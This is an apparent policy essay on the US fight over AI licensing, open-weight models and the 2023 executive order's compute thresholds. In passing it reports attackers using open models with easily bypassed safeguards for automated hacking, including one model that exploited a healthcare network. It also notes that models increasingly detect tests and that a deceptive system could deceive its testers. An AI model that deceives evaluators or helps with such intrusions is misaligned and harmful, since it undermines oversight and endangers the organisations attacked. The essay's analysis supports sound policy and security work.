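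The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the last one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the attacker is about 2.6 times as effective. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would reveal the increase. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

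Developers have been slow to compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Most evaluations still do not do so systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Testing has also become harder because models are increasingly able to detect tests.

### Biological misuse

In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues reported that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the same information was on the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, which found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. They also noted that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. These findings helped the defenders of open models at the time, but the models tested are now several generations old.

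In 2023 Anthropic found that its own language model, without safeguards, could speed up biological misuse compared with the internet alone, a finding that Seger and colleagues quote. The company thought the effect was probably small but could become serious in two to three years. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. This supports Seger and colleagues' worry about the next generation of models, although Claude Opus 4 was a closed model and the protections were a precaution rather than proof of harm.

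Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. This result favours release, and the team had tested what a hostile user might turn the model into, as Seger and colleagues had recommended. But a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding little risk, and the result does not show how dangerous the next model would be.

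The same month, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to make a safeguard that would survive release. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data before training a model. The model lacked that knowledge, resisted lengthy attempts to restore it through further training, and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method is only a partial defence. But the result shows that developers of open models can do more to prevent misuse than add refusals at the end of training.

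### What attackers have done with open models

Kapoor and colleagues' finding that automated hacking posed a low risk has held up poorly. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software was originally made for people testing their own organisation's defences.

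Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. Some used older open models from DeepSeek, whose safeguards he called easy to overcome. An attacker targeting a healthcare organisation in Argentina gave a model very basic instructions, and the model found and exploited a way in after 90 minutes.

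This is the evidence of real misuse that was missing in early 2024, and it supports the case for caution. But the NCSC did not estimate how many of the attacks used open models, and its mention of illegal resellers means some attackers were also getting access to closed models. A closed provider can at least shut down a reseller's accounts once it finds them, while DeepSeek cannot shut down downloaded copies.

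The agency's other findings help the campaign more. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. Most of the added risk seems to come from speed, persistence and low cost. That still matters a lot to an organisation with poor security, which might once have escaped attention for years.

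The assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools also looks doubtful. In September, David Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI system experiment on someone else's network, but a company that lets one change its own network risks breaking something it needs. Open models help with the problem Hugging Face had in getting a model to carry out its requests at all, but they don't reduce this risk.

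The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, Perrigo put the usual estimate at three to six months. By that estimate, sometime between October 2026 and January 2027 open models would have the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's proposed compulsory tests would apply to both open and closed models, but Chinese developers could publish their weights without taking the tests.

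## How the campaign worked on Congress

Opponents of licensing took their arguments to Congress in letters, public hearings and closed meetings with senators. Stability AI wrote first, sending Blumenthal and Hawley a defence of open models on 13 May 2023, three days before Altman testified (Stability AI, 2023). Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, did not dismiss the dangers, since in March he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

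The company argued that separate firms may supply the computing, train the model, host it and build the application. It also argued that the risk depends partly on what people connect the model to. A model that can move money is more dangerous than the same model running in isolation. The company warned that "overbroad rules" could eliminate open development. But it suggested risk-based measures for computing providers, model developers and application developers, so it accepted that some rules might apply to the people who train models.

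### Reactions to the May hearing

The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that Altman had dinner with more than 60 House members the evening before he testified. His first critics responded in the press. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, said startups might not have the time or money to deal with a new agency, and that licensing could severely limit open-source developers. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, doubted that one regulator could understand both healthcare and transport.

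The newspaper reported that the licence would cover products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, although Altman had said he did not want it to apply to models already on the market. Some early opponents may therefore have been objecting to a broader plan than his.

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, was more worried about censorship. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, it called licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech" and asked whether a conservative rival to ChatGPT would ever get a licence. Like open-source developers, the group also argued that compliance costs would protect OpenAI, but it did not mention open models and thought existing laws were enough. Mozilla agreed with the group about licensing but little else, as Mozilla's president made clear in November.

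Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected that nobody had worked out the details. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's proposal and said the First Amendment would make it difficult for the government to limit misinformation written by AI. The newsletter added that courts would probably strike down any law requiring a licence to produce political speech. It also argued that if regulators fear a system that can deceive people, they must expect it to deceive its testers. This is a serious problem, but it affects compulsory and voluntary testing as much as licensing.

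Senators were divided too. Peter Welch compared AI to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence. Chris Coons worried that the United States could fall behind China. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already written that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules". Opponents of a new agency cited statements like hers.

### Delangue's testimony to the House

On 22 June, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face testified before the House Science Committee. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) does not mention government licensing. Delangue asked for detailed documentation of models and datasets, and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. He also asked Congress to support the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers outside the big companies access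 to computing and data.

Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and said Hugging Face let developers restrict who could download sensitive models. As an example of what openness makes possible, he cited University of Maryland researchers who had used OPT, an open Meta model, to study watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in generated text. He also cited a Stanford study of how well developers already complied with the draft EU AI Act. BigScience, a project in which Hugging Face took part, was the only developer to score above 75%, while several companies scored below 25%. The scores suggest that open projects disclose more, but they have little bearing on whether criminals can misuse the models.

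Delangue came closer to addressing the licensing dispute when the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how to avoid stifling innovation. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Delangue said Congress should regulate the final uses of AI in particular fields, as it does with software. Representative Ted Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how America could stay ahead if its rivals could copy everything. Delangue replied that open science and open source had put the United States in the lead, and that its lead was shrinking as the field became less open. He had told another member earlier that secrecy slowed the United States down more than China. His argument is stronger for research papers than for model weights, because a rival that copies weights also avoids the cost of training.

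Two of the five witnesses had a stake in Hugging Face. One was Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux Capital, which had led the company's latest round of investment, as Lucas told the committee. Farshchi said Google and Microsoft were investing in AI startups on condition that the startups spent the money on the investors' computing services. He wanted public computing to make startups less dependent on those companies.

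Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, proposed that companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and that the government require some testing before anyone open-sourced the largest models, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Dewey Murdick of CSET said licensing might require a new agency. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher at Harvard, thought a licence might make sense above a certain scale of impact, but did not want students to need one for experiments.

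Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had doubts about licensing. She said Congress "really doesn't know enough in many cases to create a licensing regime", and that the technology was moving so fast that lawmakers or agencies might make mistakes. She preferred registration. She represented part of Silicon Valley, so she had probably heard from companies on every side, but she explained her doubts in terms of what Congress could competently do, without mentioning competition or open source.

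Other opponents wrote to committees or testified in September. The U.S. Senate's record of one hearing includes a letter from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and statements from ITIF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Yann LeCun of Meta testified at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 19 September (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

### The closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He held nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Lazzaro (2023) counted 165 guests in *2023's most pleasant surprise*. Each guest could submit a statement of up to five pages beforehand, according to Bourgon (2023) in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. The guests then joined a discussion, which lasted two or three hours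 at most sessions.

The press and public could not attend the Senate's AI Insight Forums. More than 65 senators came to the first forum but were not allowed to ask questions. Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). Mike Capps, who ran an AI company and attended the seventh forum, thought the privacy helped because no senator was performing for television. He saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes.

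Because there is no public transcript, most of what outsiders know comes from the written statements and from guests who spoke to reporters. The statements show what people asked for, but not who persuaded whom. Lobbying disclosures don't show this either. Companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter which subjects they lobbied on and roughly how much they spent in total, but not which side they took or which senators they met. Nobody can work out from these filings how much a company like Meta spent opposing licences.

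Defenders of open models attended most of the forums. Zuckerberg attended the first, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz attended the second, on innovation. Arvind Narayanan and Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, went to the fourth, where Narayanan warned senators about ineffective hiring software. Mitchell said afterwards that she would have liked more time to discuss data, including consent. Ben Brooks of Stability AI attended the seventh, on transparency and copyright.

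In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman asked for public computing and for clear law on the use of copyrighted text in training. She did not discuss licensing either. She wrote that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She said she spoke every month to organisations that wanted to publish more about their models but feared the legal consequences. For a group like hers, a shortage of computing and the threat of copyright lawsuits were more immediate problems than a licence for future models.

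Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was in the room with Biderman and Andreessen. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology and had organised the March letter that Mostaque signed. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) endorsed tiered federal licensing much like that in Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, with the strictest checks for the most capable models. Guests told Miller that the main disagreement that day was over how much regulation was reasonable. The disagreement was visible but did not seem "completely insurmountable" to Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

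### What Mozilla asked for

Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, spoke at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, on 8 November. He began his *Written Submission* (2023) by saying that regulation was necessary. He opposed a "restrictive licensing regime" because it would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. But he did not want to exempt small or open-source developers from binding rules, and he said every project, open or closed, should meet minimum standards for responsible release.

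Surman's first request was a federal privacy law. He feared that companies competing for training data would gather even more personal information. Mozilla had endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, and Surman wanted the FTC to write privacy rules until Congress passed it. He also asked for public money for techniques that protect privacy, including ways to train and run models on people's own devices.

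On liability, Surman described a company that fine-tunes a laboratory's model into a mental-health chatbot, which then gives a user harmful advice. The fault might lie in the original model, in the fine-tuning or in the decision to use the model for that purpose. He wanted responsibility to fall on whoever had caused the problem or was best placed to fix it. He told senators to be sceptical of claims that the law should regulate only the final application, because some faults, such as a tendency to invent facts, come from the original training.

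This put Surman at odds with others who opposed licensing. Delangue had recommended regulating final uses, and Ng would do so in December. Surman's position was more consistent with the evidence that models carry their flaws into products built on them, but it creates a risk for the people he was defending, because a court could hold a volunteer group that publishes weights responsible for faults in someone else's product. He asked for "a proportionate approach to open source", under which a small non-profit would face lighter duties than a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy, but he did not say where to draw the line.

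Mozilla took a sharper tone in public. In a blog post on the forum, it warned against "rushing to shut down open source AI" over speculative fears, and said people abuse closed systems too. Surman had expected someone at the forum to present open models as a threat to national security. He told Miller he was surprised that the discussion was less divided than the public debate. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the real question was what responsible open release should look like.

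### The December session on catastrophic risk

The two sides met most directly at the eighth forum, on 6 December. Schumer began by asking each of the 17 guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the March letter, told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with money at stake. Nobody published the answers, so his account cannot be checked.

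In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wanted developers to show that a potentially dangerous system would be safe before they fully trained or deployed it, which he compared to drug approval. A regulator would also have an off-switch. He wrote that governments should know where the most advanced models are, just as they know where uranium is. That becomes impossible once people can download the models, and he would let the regulator decide whether a company could publish such a model. He also proposed several publicly funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies, to avoid depending on a single powerful system.

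In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that the largest companies would use licensing to push startups aside and that the United States would lose ground to China. He also wrote, wrongly, that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, meaning that developers could now explain how models reach their conclusions. Bengio noted in his statement for the same session that researchers could not verify which goals training puts into a model. Explaining a single small behaviour of GPT-2 had taken a research paper.

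Ng made a more careful case. Besides his comparison with electric motors, he argued that good advice is only a small part of making a biological weapon, just as ChatGPT can tell people how to win an Olympic medal but winning one is still very hard. He also expected early warning of such a weapon, because drug companies would be able to produce many new cures cheaply before a terrorist group could produce a new disease. This seems too reassuring, because a weapon might be easier to make than a cure, which has to be safe and work in patients.

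Ng wanted Congress to fund NIST and the Department of Energy to estimate, step by step, the chance of each feared disaster. He also supported a bill to make social media companies share information with researchers, and wanted to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience.

Guests discussed whether warnings about AI were sincere or an attempt at regulatory capture. People Miller interviewed but did not name said the guests quickly rejected the capture theory. If they are right, one of the campaign's main arguments did badly with this audience.

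Schumer showed interest in open models. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer, "but only if leading model developers pursue a more modular and open approach". He also said Congress must create and enforce guardrails, but the statement did not mention licensing. He told reporters that open source had been "a big part of every discussion we've had" (Weber, 2023, *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios*).

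### Why Congress passed no licensing law in 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley had not turned their licensing framework into a bill by the end of the year. The AI bills that senators introduced were narrower. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored one to stop AI companies from using Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley also joined Amy Klobuchar on a bill to ban deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates. John Kennedy, who had pressed Altman for concrete rules in May, co-sponsored a bill to require labels on AI-generated content. Schumer and his co-hosts introduced a bill that would mostly have required reports and studies.

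Schumer's priorities explain part of this. In late November he promised legislation within months, with elections near the top of his list. On 6 December the hosts passed the work to the Senate's committees, and Schumer warned that it might be "extremely difficult for legislation to tackle every single issue". Creating a large new agency would have taken a lot of time, and Congress had little. The House had no Speaker for three weeks in October and could pass almost nothing, and both chambers spent much of the autumn avoiding a government shutdown.

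Party division probably affected the idea's chances of becoming law more than its early progress. A Democrat and a Republican had written the framework, and Young said in November that the forums had produced few significant disagreements over the government's role. But Republicans controlled the House, and many of them were wary of new agencies. A licensing law would also have had to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

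Existing agencies weakened the case for a new AI agency. In April, the FTC, the Justice Department and two other agencies had promised to apply their existing laws to AI. Americans for Prosperity used their statement to argue that AI was already regulated, though the agencies had not said they opposed a licensing agency. Guests at the first Senate forum also disagreed over whether to create an agency or leave regulation to bodies such as NIST.

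The campaign may have contributed by making these doubts respectable across the political spectrum. A senator who was unsure about licensing could hear similar objections from Mozilla, a venture capitalist and a libertarian think tank. The campaign also needed only to delay legislation, which was easier than writing a detailed bill and winning majorities in both chambers, as its opponents had to do. But no senator is on record as dropping support for licensing because of anything an open-source developer said.

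Congress also passed no federal privacy law in 2023, even though a House committee had approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022 with overwhelming support from both parties, and the guests at Surman's forum largely agreed that AI legislation needed privacy rules. If a bill that was already written and had that much support could stall, a one-page plan for a new licensing body could easily have failed without any campaign against it.

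## The 2023 executive order and the dispute over compute thresholds

On 30 October 2023, while the Senate was still holding its forums, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on subjects from biological weapons to discrimination in hiring. The order required companies to report to the government on very large models, but it created no licensing requirement, so developers could still train models and publish their weights without permission.

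Many opponents of licensing attacked the order anyway. Much of their criticism concerned its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation.

### What companies had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Under the text in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and report the results of its red-team tests. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidelines for those tests, a company had to report only the results of any tests it had chosen to run, such as tests of whether the model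 could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

To count as dual-use, a model had to be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt it.

A company can't easily tell in advance whether a model will meet that description, so the order also set numerical lines. They applied until the Commerce Secretary wrote better ones:

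| What the company has | When it must report |
|---|---|
| A general model | Training used more than 10^26 operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | Training used more than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast internal connections | It could perform 10^20 operations per second |

The reporting threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. Training Falcon-40B, the open model from Abu Dhabi, took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A company that used as much computing to train a model on genetic sequences would have had to report it.

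The threshold for clusters makes sense alongside the general threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or about 12 days, though a month is more realistic because chips rarely run at full speed. The government would therefore know about any site where someone could train a reportable model in about a month.

On open weights, the order only asked for advice. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the benefits and risks of models whose weights are "widely available". NTIA, the Commerce agency that ran the consultation, noted in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available* that the phrase had no agreed definition.

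The order did not make it unlawful to publish the weights of a model above the compute threshold, though a company that did so would have had little to report about how it protected them.

### Estimating a model's training computation

A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, using the rule of thumb that gave the figure for Falcon:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

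The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The order's general threshold was about 120 times higher.

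| Open model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Distance below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | about 120 times |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | about 26 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 2.6 times |

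Falcon-180B probably used the most training compute of any open model in 2023, so no open language model that year came near the order's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B also stayed below it, though it was well above the 10^25 operations set in the EU's own law. But it used about 45 times as much compute as Meta's largest open model a year earlier, so developers who were reassured by the gap in 2023 could not expect it to last.

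An outsider who does not know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate training compute from the chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. TII trained Falcon-40B on A100s for about 553,000 GPU-hours, which would have been 6.2 × 10^23 operations at full speed. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^23, so the chips would have run at about 39% of their maximum, which is a normal rate. A regulator could make the same calculation from a cloud provider's records to check a developer's report.

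### The letter to President Biden

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in the summer that licensing was unenforceable. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they and Bommasani judged the order good news on balance for people who favour openness. They noted that it left out both licensing and liability, and that every open model so far was well below the reporting threshold. The order also started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which Clément Delangue had asked the House to support in June, and told agencies to promote competition. They liked its emphasis on protecting likely targets, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. Their main complaint was that it required almost no transparency about training data or how people use models.

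Investors and founders were much more hostile. Four days after Biden signed the order, Andreessen Horowitz and others published a letter to him. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding startup Replit and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) adds that prominent academics signed too.

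The signatories thought the definition of a dual-use foundation model was so broad that it would impose heavy reporting duties on small companies. They also repeated the argument that openness improves security. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), who says he signed the letter, describes it as a request for continued talks with the administration.

The letter was wrong if it meant that startups would soon have to file reports. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost around $100 million in computing alone, and few startups could afford that. But the signatories had a point about the order's definition. Llama 2 70B and Falcon-40B both had tens of billions of parameters, and whether someone could "easily" modify them to do something dangerous was a matter of opinion. They were exempt from reporting only because they fell below the compute threshold, which the Commerce Secretary could change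 without a vote in Congress.

Some critics also called the order regulatory capture. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously" regulatory capture, including its approach to open-source software. Le wrote that the White House had let only the leaders of large technology companies weigh in. Biden had met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May, and in July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to him.

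That account leaves some people out. CNBC's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023) reported that Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had helped with parts of the order. It also quoted NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, attacking the order's "AI red tape wishlist". The group's opposition is evidence against the claim that the large companies wrote the order for themselves.

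Hugging Face was also unhappy with the order, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, shared the order's aims but thought it relied too much on red-teaming. She compared red-teaming to whack-a-mole because testers look for problems only after training. She wanted developers to foresee problems by evaluating a model as they added data.

### Whether computation is a good measure of danger

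Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, told CNBC that the threshold was a poor measure of safety and would discourage newcomers from building large models. Narayanan and colleagues agreed that it was a poor measure of safety, and doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be. But they thought the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks.

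Sara Hooker made the most detailed case against thresholds in 2024, when she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds written into rules are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that a count of training operations does not capture gains made after training. Users can get more out of a finished model by having it reason at length before answering, or by having it generate many answers and keeping the best one.

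Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They defend it as a first filter because developers who use more computation tend to get more capable models, which tend to be riskier. A company can easily calculate the figure before training, and an outsider can check it. Computation also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers.

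In their scheme, a model above the compute threshold gets closer attention, such as safety tests, and what its developer must do depends on the results. They thought that the order and the EU's law mostly used thresholds this way, and that Hooker had misdescribed both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds are too imperfect to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

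The alternatives to a compute threshold are more accurate, but they come too late for a regulator to use in choosing which models to test. Andrew Ng wanted duties to depend on the number of users, which a regulator can count only after release. Sam Altman had preferred a threshold based on capability, which a regulator can test only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler would keep the compute threshold and add measures like these to it.

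The harm from an imperfect filter depends on what the rule requires of the models it catches. If a harmless model is above the threshold, a reporting rule makes its developer file some paperwork, but a licensing rule could delay its release by months. Neither rule covers a dangerous model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works better for reporting than for licensing, even though a licensing agency could also use compute only to decide who has to apply.

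DeepSeek's R1 showed that a compute threshold can miss a highly capable model, which makes Hooker's argument look stronger than it did when she made it. The Chinese company built R1 on a model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, about a thirtieth of the order's threshold, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Doing well on those tests does not make a model dangerous, but R1 was one of the most capable models in the world when DeepSeek published it, and an American company could have trained it without sending a report.

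### Where the line should go as training gets cheaper

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, objected to fixed numbers of any kind. In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, he imagined officials in the early days of the PC capping spreadsheets at 255 rows. They might have taken 255 for a natural limit, though it came from chips that would be obsolete in five years. He thought a fixed limit merely pushes engineers to find a way around it.

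Sinofsky quoted the order's numbers but left out the sentence before them, which made them temporary. The Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace them and then update the replacements regularly. The order was therefore less rigid than Sinofsky suggested, but its flexibility strengthens the investors' complaint, since a developer could not know what the threshold would be in two years.

It is also unclear whether an official should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower it. But developers also keep using more computation, about four times as much each year by Heim and Koessler's figures, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. If most of these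 models turn out to be harmless, the threshold should go up.

Heim and Koessler list both considerations but do not say which should take priority. They add that as training gets cheaper, organisations with less money will cross a fixed threshold, so the burden will gradually reach the smaller developers that a high threshold was meant to spare. Officials could raise the threshold to exempt them, but might then miss cheaply trained models with dangerous abilities. Better tests of what those models can do would be more useful for this decision than better estimates of the compute used to train them.

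Sinofsky also admitted that he had no idea where 10^26 came from, but guessed that people testifying before Congress had proposed a number that would not disrupt their own plans. The first part of his guess was close. Jason Matheny of RAND had suggested to a House committee in June that training runs of that size be reported, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used the number as an example in July. It is less clear how the number would have favoured those companies, since they would be among the first to reach it.

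### Fine-tuning, and stopping just short

Narayanan and colleagues thought that the rule would miss fine-tuned models. Someone can download an open model and train it to behave very differently with little compute, so the new version would not need a report. Dylan Dean, a software engineer, feared instead that the rule would cover small businesses that fine-tune someone else's model. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), he pointed out that the order did not say whether the compute used for the original training counts toward the fine-tuned model's total. If it does, such a business might exceed the threshold.

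Dean was right that the text was unclear, but in 2023 only someone who adapted a model already just below the threshold of 10^26 operations could have crossed it by accident. Fine-tuning Stanford's Alpaca took three hours on eight A100s, which is at most 2.7 × 10^19 operations. The threshold was nearly four million times higher. Adding the computation used to train the original LLaMA would not have brought the total close. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in the original training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

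The worry that the rule would miss fine-tuned models is more serious. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even so, they would count only the main run, because fine-tuning adds little to the total and downstream developers repeat it constantly. The EU decided to count both the main run and fine-tuning. Leaving out later training is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning after the main run.

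The order's definition partly addressed this problem by including models that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous. The developer of a very large open model would therefore have had to report it even if the original version was harmless. But the definition did not cover the many smaller models below the compute threshold.

Narayanan and colleagues also expected some developers to keep training compute just below 10^26 operations if the reporting requirement proved burdensome. Models would then split into two tiers, frontier models of any size and models designed to avoid reporting.

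Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses less computation generally gets a less capable model, so avoiding the threshold also reduces the risk. This is true of a developer who trains for a shorter time, but less true of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, as Stanford did with Alpaca. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes distillation as a way to get comparable abilities with much less computation.

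Few companies would have had much reason to keep a model below the order's compute threshold. By The Future Society's estimate, even the European Parliament's much heavier rules would have added less than 0.1% to the cost of a model that size. A company that could afford to train such a model was unlikely to settle for a worse one to avoid filing reports, though it might do so to avoid a licence that took ten months.

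### Whether reporting would lead to licensing

Ng treated the order as a step towards something stricter, telling CNBC that he feared "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source and stifle innovation". Narayanan and colleagues also thought that the register of large models might lead to licensing or liability, but said the government could equally use it in ways that suited open developers.

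Parts of the order's text support Ng's suspicion. It required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. "Publication" would include releasing weights. The consultation on open models had to consider regulation as well as voluntary measures. Once officials had a legal definition of a dangerous model, a compute threshold for identifying one and a list of the companies that trained such models, they would have had most of the administrative basis for a licensing system.

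But officials would still have needed the power to refuse permission, which the order did not give them. A general licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law, and Congress had just shown that one was unlikely. Opposing every rule that might make a later one easier would also mean opposing incident reports and safety documentation, which many open developers supported. Ng himself wanted companies with many users to disclose more.

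*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that if companies report valuable details about their computing to regulators, spies will try to steal those details. This risk would mostly have affected companies that keep their methods secret.

The order lasted less than 15 months, which was too short to settle the argument. In that time it did not become a licensing system, and by the formula's estimate no published open language model crossed the general compute threshold.

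### Revocation, and the models that have passed 10^26

Sinofsky had warned that executive orders are a poor basis for planning, because new presidents tend to cancel their predecessors' orders on their first day. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. According to CyberScoop, the Trump administration began with almost no restrictions on AI but later set up voluntary testing. State laws continued to use the 10^26 compute threshold.

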